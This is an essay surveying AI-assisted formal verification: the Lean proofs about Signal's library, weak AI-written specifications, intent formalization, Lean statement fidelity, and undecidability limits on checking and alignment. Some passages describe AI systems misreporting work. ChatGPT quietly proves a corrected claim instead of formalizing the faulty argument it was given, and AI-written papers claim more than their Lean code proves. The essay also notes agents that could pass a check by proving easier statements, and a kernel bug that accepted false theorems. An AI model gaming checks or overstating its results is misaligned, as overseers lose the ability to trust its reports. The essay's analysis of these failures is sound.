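Google DeepMind took on properties that no fuzz test contains. Signal is a messaging app, and its protocol also protects messages on WhatsApp. In November 2026 Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, presented proofs about libsignal, the protocol's reference implementation. They cover how two people's devices agree on keys at the start of a conversation and how they change keys as it continues. The main properties are these:

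- Handshake secrecy: an attacker cannot learn the key that the two devices agree on at the start.
- Authentication: someone who is not a party to the conversation cannot pass for one.
- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after a theft of keys, later messages become safe again, as long as the attacker does not actively interfere with the next change of keys.

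The attacker in these theorems controls the network and the servers and can steal long-term keys or everything on one party's device. The anoni.net community's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026) reports that researchers wrote the specifications with AI models and that human experts reviewed each one. AI agents then wrote all the proofs in Lean, another proof assistant. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification, so an agent could not succeed by proving an easier statement.

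The paper puts the proofs at about 6.5 million lines. The summary attached to the announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, gives "over three million lines", which is consistent but much less informative. Five people completed the proof work in four weeks, or about 0.4 person-years. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines for CompCert, a verified compiler that people finished in 2005. The tasks are too different for an exact ratio, and the four weeks exclude the work of building the AI. Even so, labour was among the main obstacles to verification, and this project needed little enough of it that many software companies could afford the same amount.

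The proofs apply to unmodified library code after an ordinary compiler has turned it into instructions for 64-bit ARM processors, the kind found in most phones. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the researchers verified only a small command-line program that uses libsignal for conversations between two people. The proofs do not cover group chats or the code that generates keys.

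DeepMind's researchers used two models of cryptography. The symbolic model assumes the cryptographic algorithms are perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message. In that model, the secrecy of the first key exchange holds even against a future quantum computer. The computational model is more realistic because it lets an attacker calculate with the actual bytes, but its theorems cover only attackers with conventional computers. Signal recently added a component meant to restore security after keys are stolen, even against an attacker with a quantum computer. For this component, the researchers proved only that the combined system is no weaker than the older one.

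Some of the remaining assumptions are about people. The theorems assume that each party uses a single device and already holds the other's true identity key, and both statements belong to K in Zave and Jackson's terms. If an attacker substitutes a false key when two people first make contact, and neither compares keys, the software can meet S while the attacker reads the messages. The theorems also exclude side channels, through which an attacker infers a key from a device's timing or power consumption. Fetzer's point about physical machines applies here, because two processors can carry out the same instructions correctly and leak different amounts of information.

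DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it examined, according to a WIRED report quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026). The contrast with the hundreds of bugs in the other study is unsurprising, because cryptographers had examined Signal for years and its developers wrote libsignal in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors. To test the specifications, the researchers put two old vulnerabilities back into copies of the code, and the system proved both versions insecure. This is useful evidence, because a specification too weak to exclude anything would have allowed both, but the test covered only two bugs that the researchers already knew about.

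### The trusted base

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. It excludes the proof itself, because the proof checker's kernel rejects any wrong step, whatever its source. For the Signal proofs, the trusted base includes about 18,000 lines of specifications and definitions and another 8,000 that describe what ARM instructions do. Together, that is about one line for every 250 lines of proof. The trusted base also includes Lean's kernel and the unproved assumptions about cryptography.

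What engineers have to trust depends on whether they prove a theorem about source code or compiled code. If the theorem is about source code, they also have to trust the compiler or prove it correct, as the CompCert project did. If it is about compiled code, they have to trust a description of the processor instead of the compiler. Leip argues that this is a good exchange because a description of the processor is simpler and can be used for programs in any language. The proof is much longer, but its length matters less when an AI system writes it.

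A bug in the trusted base, the parts of a system that a proof assumes are correct, can undermine even a perfect proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a blog post, describes an attempt to break a version of the compression library zlib written and verified in Lean. In 105 million runs, the author found no memory errors in the application code, which is impressive for a kind of software that often has them. But the author did find two bugs outside what the proofs cover, one of them a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs to run.

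People still have to read the trusted base, and this has become a large part of the work. The cryptography company Succinct tried formal verification with Claude and found that definitions and theorem statements were harder to write than proofs. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* calls writing them the main human bottleneck. Claude's definitions worked but were hard to read, and the team spent most of its time revising them until an auditor could follow them.

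De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were therefore right that nobody would read such proofs. No one will read 6.5 million lines, let alone 180 million. The social process they described can now be applied to the specifications instead, but these 26,000 lines would still fill about 500 printed pages, and most are as tedious to read as the proofs. DeepMind published its specifications, so outside experts can look for mistakes in them, and how far the result should be trusted depends partly on whether they do.

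### Not crashing and doing the job well

The property proved for the 123 libraries is unusually easy to specify because almost every program should have it. A library should not write outside its own memory, whatever the library is for. Violations are also easy to recognise. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors when searching for vulnerabilities because a crash or a standard monitoring tool reveals them, whereas a program with a logic error keeps working. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as conflicts between a program's behaviour and the implicit rules for how it should work. Automated tools rarely detect these bugs because the rules differ between programs and often nobody has written them down.

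Freedom from crashes is also a very partial specification. A GIF library that returned immediately without decoding anything would satisfy it, just as a program that always returns the empty list satisfies half the specification of sorting. Some fuzz tests check slightly more. For example, a test might compress some data, decompress it and assert that the result equals the original. A proof that the assertion never fails would show that the library does part of its job, but the test's author had to know what that job was to write the assertion.

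Some software has a definition of correct behaviour that exists independently of its tests. In two such cases in the Anthropic and Theorem study, Claude proved more than the absence of crashes. It proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the public standard for that data format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal account of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. That account could be wrong, so the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the disagreements were all known edge cases.

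Signal falls between these cases and a system with no agreed definition of success. Its theorems did not come from a test, but cryptographers had spent decades refining definitions of properties such as forward secrecy, and Signal's designers had chosen which of these properties they wanted. The researchers and their AI models still had to turn these goals into exact statements about a particular program, and experts had to judge whether the statements were the right ones.

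AI has made proofs much easier to produce in all these projects, but where the specification comes from has limited what the projects prove. An engineer can take "does not crash" from an existing test and "conforms to RFC 1950" from a document that other engineers agreed on. No test or standard defines good play in chess or a good flow of traffic, so anyone who wanted a proof would first have to decide what the theorem should be.

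## From what people want to a formal statement

Deciding what the theorem should be can be hard even for a very small program. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out that a request to remove the duplicates from a list of whole numbers has two readings. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, it could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. A language model will typically write code for the first reading without asking which one the user meant. A user who meant the second then gets a program that runs and looks sensible but does the wrong thing.

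Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. Proving that the program meets a formal statement narrows the gap to the difference between what the user wants and that statement, leaving aside assumptions about the machine and the world.

Lahiri makes the second reading precise with two conditions. Every number in the output must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the output. These conditions rule out 1, 2, 3, 4. But they permit 4, 3, 1, where the change in order may or may not matter. They also permit 1, 1, 3, 4, which contains a duplicate, because they do not limit how often a number can occur in the output.

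### How much to specify

People can close part of the gap with much less than a full specification. A test takes the least work and gives one input and its correct output. A code contract is a condition, like the two above, that the program checks every time it runs. A logical contract can also cover all possible inputs, and a verifier tries to prove it before the program runs. The programming language Dafny has such a verifier. Domain-specific languages, each made for one narrow task, are at the far end of Lahiri's range. A specification in one of these languages is complete enough for a compiler to generate the code from it. A system called 3DGen used AI to translate the written standards for 20 network data formats into such a language, and a compiler then produced provably correct programs for reading them.

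Moving along this range settles more cases but makes the specification harder for its user to judge. Almost anyone can say whether 1, 3, 4 is the right answer for one list, but far fewer people can read a page of logic and notice that it permits 1, 1, 3, 4.

### Testing a specification

Lahiri stresses that only the user can say whether a specification is right, because the intent exists only in the user's head. Tests can partly stand in for the user. Let T be a set of tests, each with an input i and a correct output o.

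- A specification is sound with respect to T if it accepts the pair (i, o) for every test in T.
- It is complete with respect to T if it rejects (i, o′) whenever o′ is an altered version of a right output o.

Some inputs have several correct outputs, so an altered output may also be correct. Lahiri therefore measures completeness as the fraction of altered outputs that the specification rejects. Engineers can calculate both scores before anyone writes the program.

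GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The first clause required that if an element is in the result, then it is in both lists, and the second required that no element occurs twice in the result. For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right result is 2, 3. The specification accepts this result, so it is sound on that test. But it also accepts the empty list, as the first attempt at specifying sorting did. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong". Changing "if" to "if and only if" in the first clause fixes the problem. Every element in both lists must then be in the result, so the empty list fails because 2 is missing.

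The scores are only as reliable as the tests. If a language model misreads "remove duplicates" and writes both the specification and the tests, the specification can score perfectly and still be wrong. A score also can't show what the user cares about. The repaired specification accepts 3, 2 as well as 2, 3, which is a fault only if the order matters to the user.

### What AI models write

A verifier's approval is weak evidence that a specification is good. In *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) examined 14,936 specifications of Java methods that a verifier had accepted, nearly all written by language models. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, so they placed no requirements on the output. The verifier accepts such a specification because no program can violate it.

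Misu and colleagues give the example of a method that switches a letter between lowercase and capital and leaves other characters alone. The model's specification required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a program could turn "a" into "Q". It set no condition on the result for a capital letter, and it excluded characters such as "+", which the method can handle. Only 35.6% of the accepted specifications both held on most valid runs and rejected most wrong outputs. The six models in the study, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were well behind the best by late 2026. When the researchers gave coding agents these measurements as feedback, the agents wrote better specifications, including on tests they had not seen.

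Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, gave a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 350 specification-writing tasks in Lean. Between 69% and 96% of its attempts passed Lean's type checker, depending on the prompts and the set of tasks, but passing shows only that a statement is well formed. They also wrote a specification to expose a weakness in scoring by outputs. It accepted every right output in the tests and rejected every wrong one. However, its precondition, which defines which inputs the specification covers, excluded every input the program had to handle, so the specification guaranteed nothing for those inputs. This constructed example doesn't show how often models make the same mistake.

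Results are better where good tests exist. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together wrote specifications and proof hints that let Dafny verify 98.2% of 110 programs of moderate complexity. In a few cases the researchers extended the test suites with statements that were expected to fail, and the suites together then exposed every defective specification. Whoever wrote the tests had already worked out what right answers looked like, which is a large part of specifying a program.

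Another way to look for misreadings is to have two models read the same text separately. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, tried this on the rules for who may join a clinical trial, such as limits on age or blood pressure. One model wrote a specification, another wrote a program, and Dafny checked whether the two matched. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the specification and program matched for 59.3% of the documents that Maji could compare. With a newer pair, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4-mini, they matched for only 34.4%, and for 42.7% they set incompatible limits on the same quantity. Some of this disagreement comes from the design, because Maji told one model to read literally and the other to infer what the clinicians meant. In an earlier version of the experiment, both models received the same list of facts already extracted from the text, and the specification and program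 matched at the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. That agreement was no evidence that the list was right, because the models had not interpreted the text separately.

### A theorem about faithful translation

Mathematicians write more carefully than most people who ask for software, yet no computer program can reliably translate everything they might write. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, prove this with a passage from an imaginary textbook. The textbook lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients, picks one of them, p, and continues:

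1. Let N be the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ.
2. Let r = 1/(N + 1).
3. Then, obviously, (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The last step is school algebra, provided that r is a number. The equation 2x₁ + 2x₂ − n = 0 has a solution when n is 0 but not when n is 1, because 2x₁ + 2x₂ is always even. So N is 1 and r is 1/2. But the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has a solution for every n, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so N and r do not exist and the last step does not apply.

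A careless translation hides this. Lean's mathematical library has a function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes N equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and Lean accepts the proof. The theorem is true, but it is about a number that the textbook never defined. Programmers meet the same problem with phrases like "the customer's latest order", which refers to nothing if the customer has never ordered.

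Bastounis and colleagues argue that a faithful translator has to refuse when r does not exist, so it has to find out whether r exists. They prove that no algorithm can do this for every polynomial once there are nine or more unknowns. Their proof uses the classic result that, for any program, one can write down a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. N therefore exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which asks whether a program stops on one given input. Deciding whether a program runs forever on some input is harder, because even a machine with every answer to the halting problem could not do it for every program.

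The question about N has the form "is there an n such that, for every choice of the x's, the equation fails?" Logicians rank unsolvable problems by how many switches between "there is" and "for every" are needed to state them. This ranking is called the arithmetical hierarchy, and each rank contains problems that a machine could not solve even with all the answers from the ranks below. Bastounis and colleagues add more switches to the first line of the passage to get a translation problem at every rank from the second upwards. A translator that handled all these passages would have to solve problems of every rank, so its task is harder than any single problem in the hierarchy.

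The theorem is about a translator that must answer every such passage with either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that there is none. Human translators do not work under that rule. One who could not tell whether N existed would ask the author or leave the question open, and an AI system can do the same. Real authors also tend to show that a number exists before they use it, and for a particular polynomial somebody may find a proof either way, as the two equations above illustrate.

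The result also depends on a strict standard of faithfulness. One could translate the passage as "there is a smallest n without a solution, and the r calculated from it satisfies the identity". Bertrand Russell analysed phrases such as "the present King of France" in this way in 1905. A program could write this statement in Lean for any polynomial, and where N does not exist, the statement is false. The uncomputable step would then be deciding whether the statement is true, not writing it. Bastounis and colleagues would presumably object that the textbook assumes N exists rather than asserting it. That is a fair point about the English, but an engineer would usually prefer the version that states the assumption.

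AI systems now translate long texts into formal language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026, an Anthropic model produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Xena's *FLT* (2026), the Lean proof follows one written account of the proof, published in 1995.

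Other projects have gone less well. Hales counts Meta's translation of large parts of 26 textbooks among the year's milestones. Meta claimed to have translated 56% of the target statements in one of these books, but Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who checked that book and could not find a translated statement without a fatal error.

### What "checked in Lean" covers

A correct Lean theorem may not show that the accompanying written proof is right. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to put this argument into Lean, it produced a correct proof instead. They found a subtler mismatch in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an outside force, can have solutions that blow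 up in finite time. One step of the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives of another function, but the Lean version needs five and so proves a weaker result. The Lean theorem about blow-up still holds, but it does not verify that step of the paper.

This matters to mathematicians, who want to learn from the written argument, but much less for software, where hardly anyone cares how a proof works. With software, the danger is in the statement being proved and the definitions it uses.

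Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog of the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project, sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI system wrote it:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Computers can do most of the work of answering the last three questions. Compiling can take a lot of memory, and Buzzard needed a machine with 500 gigabytes for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The third question matters because Lean lets an author skip a step with the word "sorry" or add an axiom that assumes what the proof needs. The fourth matters because the kernel can have bugs. In July 2026 Lean (2026) released a fix for one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem, even a false one.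 Checking with a second, independently written kernel helps, although the bug's discoverer showed that a single proof could get past two kernels by exploiting a different bug in each.

Answering the first question takes somebody who understands both versions. The Xena post gives a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. It is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot this quickly, but longer statements are harder to check. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He considered the proof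 itself by far the best evidence that the statement was right.

This reasoning works for the classification because the theorem states that the list is complete. If a definition described the wrong group, the right one would be missing and the theorem would be false, so nobody could prove it. The reasoning fails for many software specifications because their errors make them too weak. The faulty specification of common elements was easier to prove than the right one, so proving it was no evidence that it was strong enough.

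People also claim more than the Lean code states. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and the Xena post counts 290 results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a similar check of 26 Lean files behind a website that AI models write. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

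Experts make mistakes of this kind too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reports two errors in the mathematical specification behind libcrux, a verified cryptography library, though this is one side's account of a dispute with the library's developers. The easiest case is a mathematician checking their own theorem. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes how AI now makes this possible for research papers. The mathematician knows what the theorem should be and can compare the Lean statement with it, whereas someone who orders software often has no such text to compare with.

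### Engines and car seats

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which of its properties have been verified. When verification took years of expert work, readers could assume that the properties were worth proving, because researchers staked their reputations on them and reviewers examined the results. Readers can no longer assume this now that AI has made such proofs abundant.

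Keles also argues that the parts of a system closest to its users have no single notion of correctness. A database is like a car's engine, which has a simple interface and a well-defined job, while a user interface is more like the seat. Designers can draw on guidelines, customers' requests and taste, but they have no formula for a good seat.

The person who asked to "remove duplicates" probably had one of the two readings in mind, and a single question would have revealed which. With the seat, there may be no settled intention to discover. Similarly, one passenger may want a train timetable that fits on a single screen while another wants large type, and neither wish is the correct specification. A designer can offer both layouts but still has to choose which one appears first. Keles accepts that engineers can specify some properties even here. For example, the web's accessibility guidelines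 require most text to have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background. Software can check this, but a page that passes may still be unpleasant to use.

### Finding a specification by dialogue

Wayne observes that people often don't know what specification they want. Someone who wants software to distinguish parks from birds can provide pictures of each but not a definition. Pictures may be enough to start with, because people can recognise what they want before they can define it.

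*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system built around this ability. A programmer describes a function in plain English, and a language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly. The programmer then says whether the output in that test is right. If ten candidates remain and the test splits them five and five, either answer eliminates half of them. The programmer can also reply that the function need not handle that input. After a few rounds, TiCoder returns the remaining programs and the approved tests.

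Lahiri gives the example of a request to find the shared elements of two lists. The programmer approves a test in which [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] give [2, 3], but rejects one in which [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. The rejection establishes that each shared element should appear only once, which the programmer may not have considered before seeing the test.

In a study with 15 programmers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%, according to Lahiri, who helped to develop it. Fakhoury and colleagues also ran a larger simulation that took its answers from a known correct solution instead of a person. The share of correct programs rose by about 46 percentage points within five questions. The user study was small, the tasks were short functions, and real users make mistakes that the simulated one did not, but the gain is large for so few yes-or-no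 answers. Fakhoury and colleagues concede that the method may fail when users cannot judge the tests, which is likely for much specialised software.

The dialogue can continue after people start using the program. Wayne suggests beginning with what customers certainly do not want, such as crashes, security holes or a writing program deleting chapters of a user's book. The developers can prove that those things never happen and add further requirements as they learn what people like. It helps if proofs take little effort, because each change to the specification may require new ones.

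This approach gives up a complete standard, fixed in advance, for judging the system. The approved answers cover the questions that somebody thought to ask, and TiCoder prioritises questions on which its candidates disagree. If every candidate keeps one copy of each number, TiCoder is unlikely to ask whether the user meant something else by "remove duplicates". A proof can show only that the program meets the requirements stated so far, and people may discover a missing one when the program does something they dislike. With a list of numbers, they can complain and have the program corrected, but in a clinical trial they might discover the missing requirement only after a patient who should have been excluded has taken the drug.

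## Limits set by description length and computability

Better questions might have uncovered the missing requirement in the clinical trial before anyone took the drug. But some obstacles would remain even for people who knew exactly what they wanted. Their requirements might take too long to write down, or be impossible for any algorithm to check, or there might be no way to tell what a system will do without running it. Theorems support each of these worries, but they rule out less than people often suppose.

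### Most functions have no short description

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, such as a string of bits, is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, because the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the record. The choice of programming language makes little difference, since an interpreter of fixed length lets programs written in one language run in another.

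A counting argument shows that low complexity is rare. A function that takes ten binary inputs and returns one binary output, such as a rule for approving loans from ten yes-or-no answers, has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible input combinations. It can return 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ such functions. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are under 1,000 bits long, and each describes at most one function, so fewer than one function in 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, has a description that short. For all the others, the shortest description is about as long as a full table of the 1,024 results.

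The argument only counts descriptions, so it applies to any possible language. More inputs make the problem much worse. With 300 inputs, the table would have more rows than there are atoms in the observable universe.

But people have no use for most functions. The table of a typical one looks like a series of coin tosses, so knowing the results for some applicants doesn't help predict the next. People want functions with a pattern, such as "approve if at least seven answers are yes", and stating the pattern gives a short description. Any program is also a description of the function it computes, so that function has a description no longer than the program. A program is useless as a standard for its own behaviour, because it meets that standard trivially. But because the program is a description, all existing software is among the rare exceptions that can be described briefly, and the counting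 argument cannot show that a working system is too complex to describe.

Partial specifications can be shorter still. "Reject anyone who answers no to every question" fits on one line. Half of the 2¹⁰²⁴ functions satisfy it, and almost none of those functions has a short complete description. Similarly, the requirement that a library never crashes is the same length whether the library is large or small.

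A short description may also take a very long time to use. A short program could play perfect chess by trying every possible continuation, if it had enough time.

### Too complex to specify, or too contested

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues for building narrow, well-specified AI systems instead of general ones, but concedes that some tasks, such as translating text or recommending content, may be too complex to specify. It cites a conjecture that many tasks have no formal specification shorter than a million lines of code. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act is 144 pages long and still far from formal.

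The conjecture is plausible but hard to test. A long document doesn't rule out a shorter description. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so there is no general way to find out whether one exists.

A computer could handle a million-line specification, since computers can check far longer proofs. But people would have to judge whether its roughly 19,000 printed pages describe what they want.

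The other limit is disagreement, for example about which posts a social network should remove. Some people may not know what they would prefer. A longer specification does not help with either problem. If two people have short, precise rules that conflict, no rule can satisfy both, however long it is.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest specifying how to make the decision instead of what the decision should be. Societies have never had a formula for the right punishment for every crime, but their constitutions specify how to change the law. Similarly, the WeBuildAI project gave donors, recipients, volunteers and the non-profit organisation in charge a say in how software allocated donated food. They could write down their own preferences as a model or let the software learn one. Engineers could verify that such a system combines the votes as agreed, without specifying who should get the food.

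Somebody still has to decide who votes and how much each vote counts. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, raises this objection to a similar proposal, to have a fair process choose the principles that AI systems follow, because people would then have to define a fair process. This may be the easier problem, since people often accept the result of a vote they lost. But proving that the software counts votes correctly would not show that the food went to those who needed it most.

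### Rice's theorem

Even when a specification is short and everyone accepts it, there may be no general method for checking programs against it. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, covers properties that depend only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input. Sorting every list is such a property, but having fewer than 100 lines is not. The theorem states that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has the property.

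The proof shows that such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Suppose that an algorithm called Check could always tell whether a program sorts every list. To find out whether some program A halts on an input i, write a new program T that does the following with any list:

1. Run A on i and ignore the result.
2. Sort the list and return it.

If A halts on i, T reaches step 2 and sorts every list. If A runs forever, T never returns anything. Check always returns an answer, so we could use its result on T to determine whether A halts on i. But no algorithm can solve the halting problem, so Check cannot exist.

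The same construction works for other properties. If a program that never returns anything lacks the property, step 2 can be any program that has it. If such a program has the property, step 2 can be any program that lacks it, and the verdict then has the opposite meaning.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure a task's complexity by the length of its formal specification, which they define as a program that decides whether any given program is correct. Rice's theorem also rules out such a program, even for sorting. The measure works better if the specification checks one input and output at a time, which takes only a few lines for sorting.

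### What Rice's theorem leaves open

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) infers from the theorem that any non-trivial alignment property is undecidable for an AGI that can carry out any computation. This is right if one algorithm has to judge every such system. But a particular system may still be verifiable, just as a certain short program can be shown to halt even though the halting problem is undecidable.

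A checker can avoid the problem by rejecting any program it cannot verify. Many compilers reject any program that might add a number to a word, including some that would never reach the faulty line. Programmers can usually rewrite those programs to pass. Another option is to require a proof with each program, as in the work on Signal. No algorithm can find a proof for every correct program, but checking a proof is a routine calculation.

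Programmers can also restrict themselves to programs that are easy to verify. In a language where every loop repeats a fixed number of times, every program halts. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose building AI the same way, starting with components that provably have a desired property and combining them only by operations that provably preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems with the property, though it excludes many others.

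An operation that seems harmless can destroy the property. Melo and colleagues give the example of a language model that always stops after a limited number of steps. If another program calls the model repeatedly until it produces a certain answer, the resulting agent may never stop.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* also appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that a system can be safe without being provably safe. An example is a program that searches through every proof in some formal system and does harm only if it finds a contradiction. If the formal system is consistent, the program is harmless. But a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that this program is harmless.

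An engineer who insists on proof would not use that program. This partly supports Sussman's complaint, because a rule that admits only provably safe programs will always exclude some safe ones. But the theorems do not show that people need any of the excluded programs.

### When checking is possible but slow

Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so a checker could in principle examine them all, but there are usually too many. If a traffic light has three colours, ten lights have 59,049 combinations and 100 lights have about 5 × 10⁴⁷. At a billion combinations a second, checking them all would take more than 10³¹ years. Computer scientists call this growth "state explosion".

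Engineers often write requirements for such systems in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Pnueli introduced to computer science in 1977. LTL adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, an engineer can require that whenever a pedestrian presses the button, the cars' light eventually turns red. A model checker is a program that determines whether every behaviour of a finite model satisfies an LTL formula.

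As Großmann notes, Sistla and Clarke showed in 1985 that this problem is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. All known methods for such problems can take exponential time. For LTL, however, the standard method's running time grows exponentially only with the length of the formula, and in proportion to the number of states. Formulas are usually short, so the number of states tends to be the bigger obstacle.

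Großmann also points out that results of this kind describe the worst case. In 1990 Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues used compact diagrams to describe large sets of states instead of listing them, and checked systems with more than 10²⁰ states. Sometimes most of the system is irrelevant to the property being checked. To verify that two crossing streets never both have a green light, a checker can leave out the other 98 lights if they do not affect that junction.

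A system with a compact description can still be hard to check. A counter with 20 binary digits has over a million states, but a few rules describe how each digit changes. A checker may still have to deal with all those states. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) observe in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that notations which allow shorter descriptions typically make questions about those descriptions harder to answer.

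The proof is for a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Some of these transformers are exponentially smaller than any equivalent LTL formula. Under standard assumptions, even deciding whether a given transformer accepts any input can therefore take doubly exponential time. If each extra unit of size doubled the number of digits in the running time, for example, ten extra units would multiply the number of digits by about a thousand. This is again a worst case, and it does not show that the transformers people train are that hard to check.

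### Building a distributed system from its specification

One might want an algorithm that produces a design from its specification, rather than one that checks a finished design. Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that this is possible for a single component with an LTL specification, though it can take doubly exponential time. A year later they proved that the problem is undecidable for distributed systems, whose components may each see different information. No algorithm can, for every specification and every arrangement of components, either produce suitable programs or correctly report that none exist.

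Their proof again uses the halting problem. In it, two components that cannot communicate each receive their own signals from outside and, after each signal, print the next line of a record of some program's run. The specification requires both to begin with the program's true starting state. If they have received equally many signals, their lines must match. If one is a signal ahead, its line must show the state one step after the other's. Neither component knows how many signals the other has received, so any false line might violate the specification. To be sure of meeting it, both must print the true record. The specification also requires the record to end with the program halting, so the components can meet it only if the program halts. An algorithm that could tell whether suitable components exist would therefore solve the halting problem.

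This matters because the parts of most large systems have different information. Each car in a city, for example, has information about its own destination but not the others'. Despite the theorem, a model checker can verify a finished distributed design with finitely many states, and an algorithm can search for designs up to a fixed size. Pnueli and Rosner also showed that construction is decidable when information flows in one direction along a chain of components, though it can take an enormous amount of computation.

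### Systems that have to run before anyone knows the result

Even a complete and exact description of a system may not help much in predicting what it will do. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if there is no substantially faster way to find its state after a million steps than to carry out the million steps. He suggested that nature contains many such systems and that this is why scientists find complex systems hard to understand.

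Wolfram's best-known examples are the elementary cellular automata. Each consists of a row of cells that hold 0 or 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸, or 256, rules. Some rules make the row settle down quickly, while others produce patterns that look random. Rule 110 can carry out any computation if it starts from a suitable row, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-term behaviour.

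Some questions about rule 110 are nevertheless easy to answer. For example, the sequence 01010 can appear in the starting row but never in a later one. Any five neighbouring cells depend on seven cells one step earlier, and none of the 128 possible combinations of those seven produces 01010. Checking these combinations is therefore enough to verify a safety property for every starting row and every later step.

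Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, searched for predictable large-scale behaviour in all 256 automata. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single value, using a fixed translation P. They then looked for a new rule B that would predict the translated row. If A is the original rule and x is any row, the condition is

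P(Aᴺ(x)) = B(P(x))

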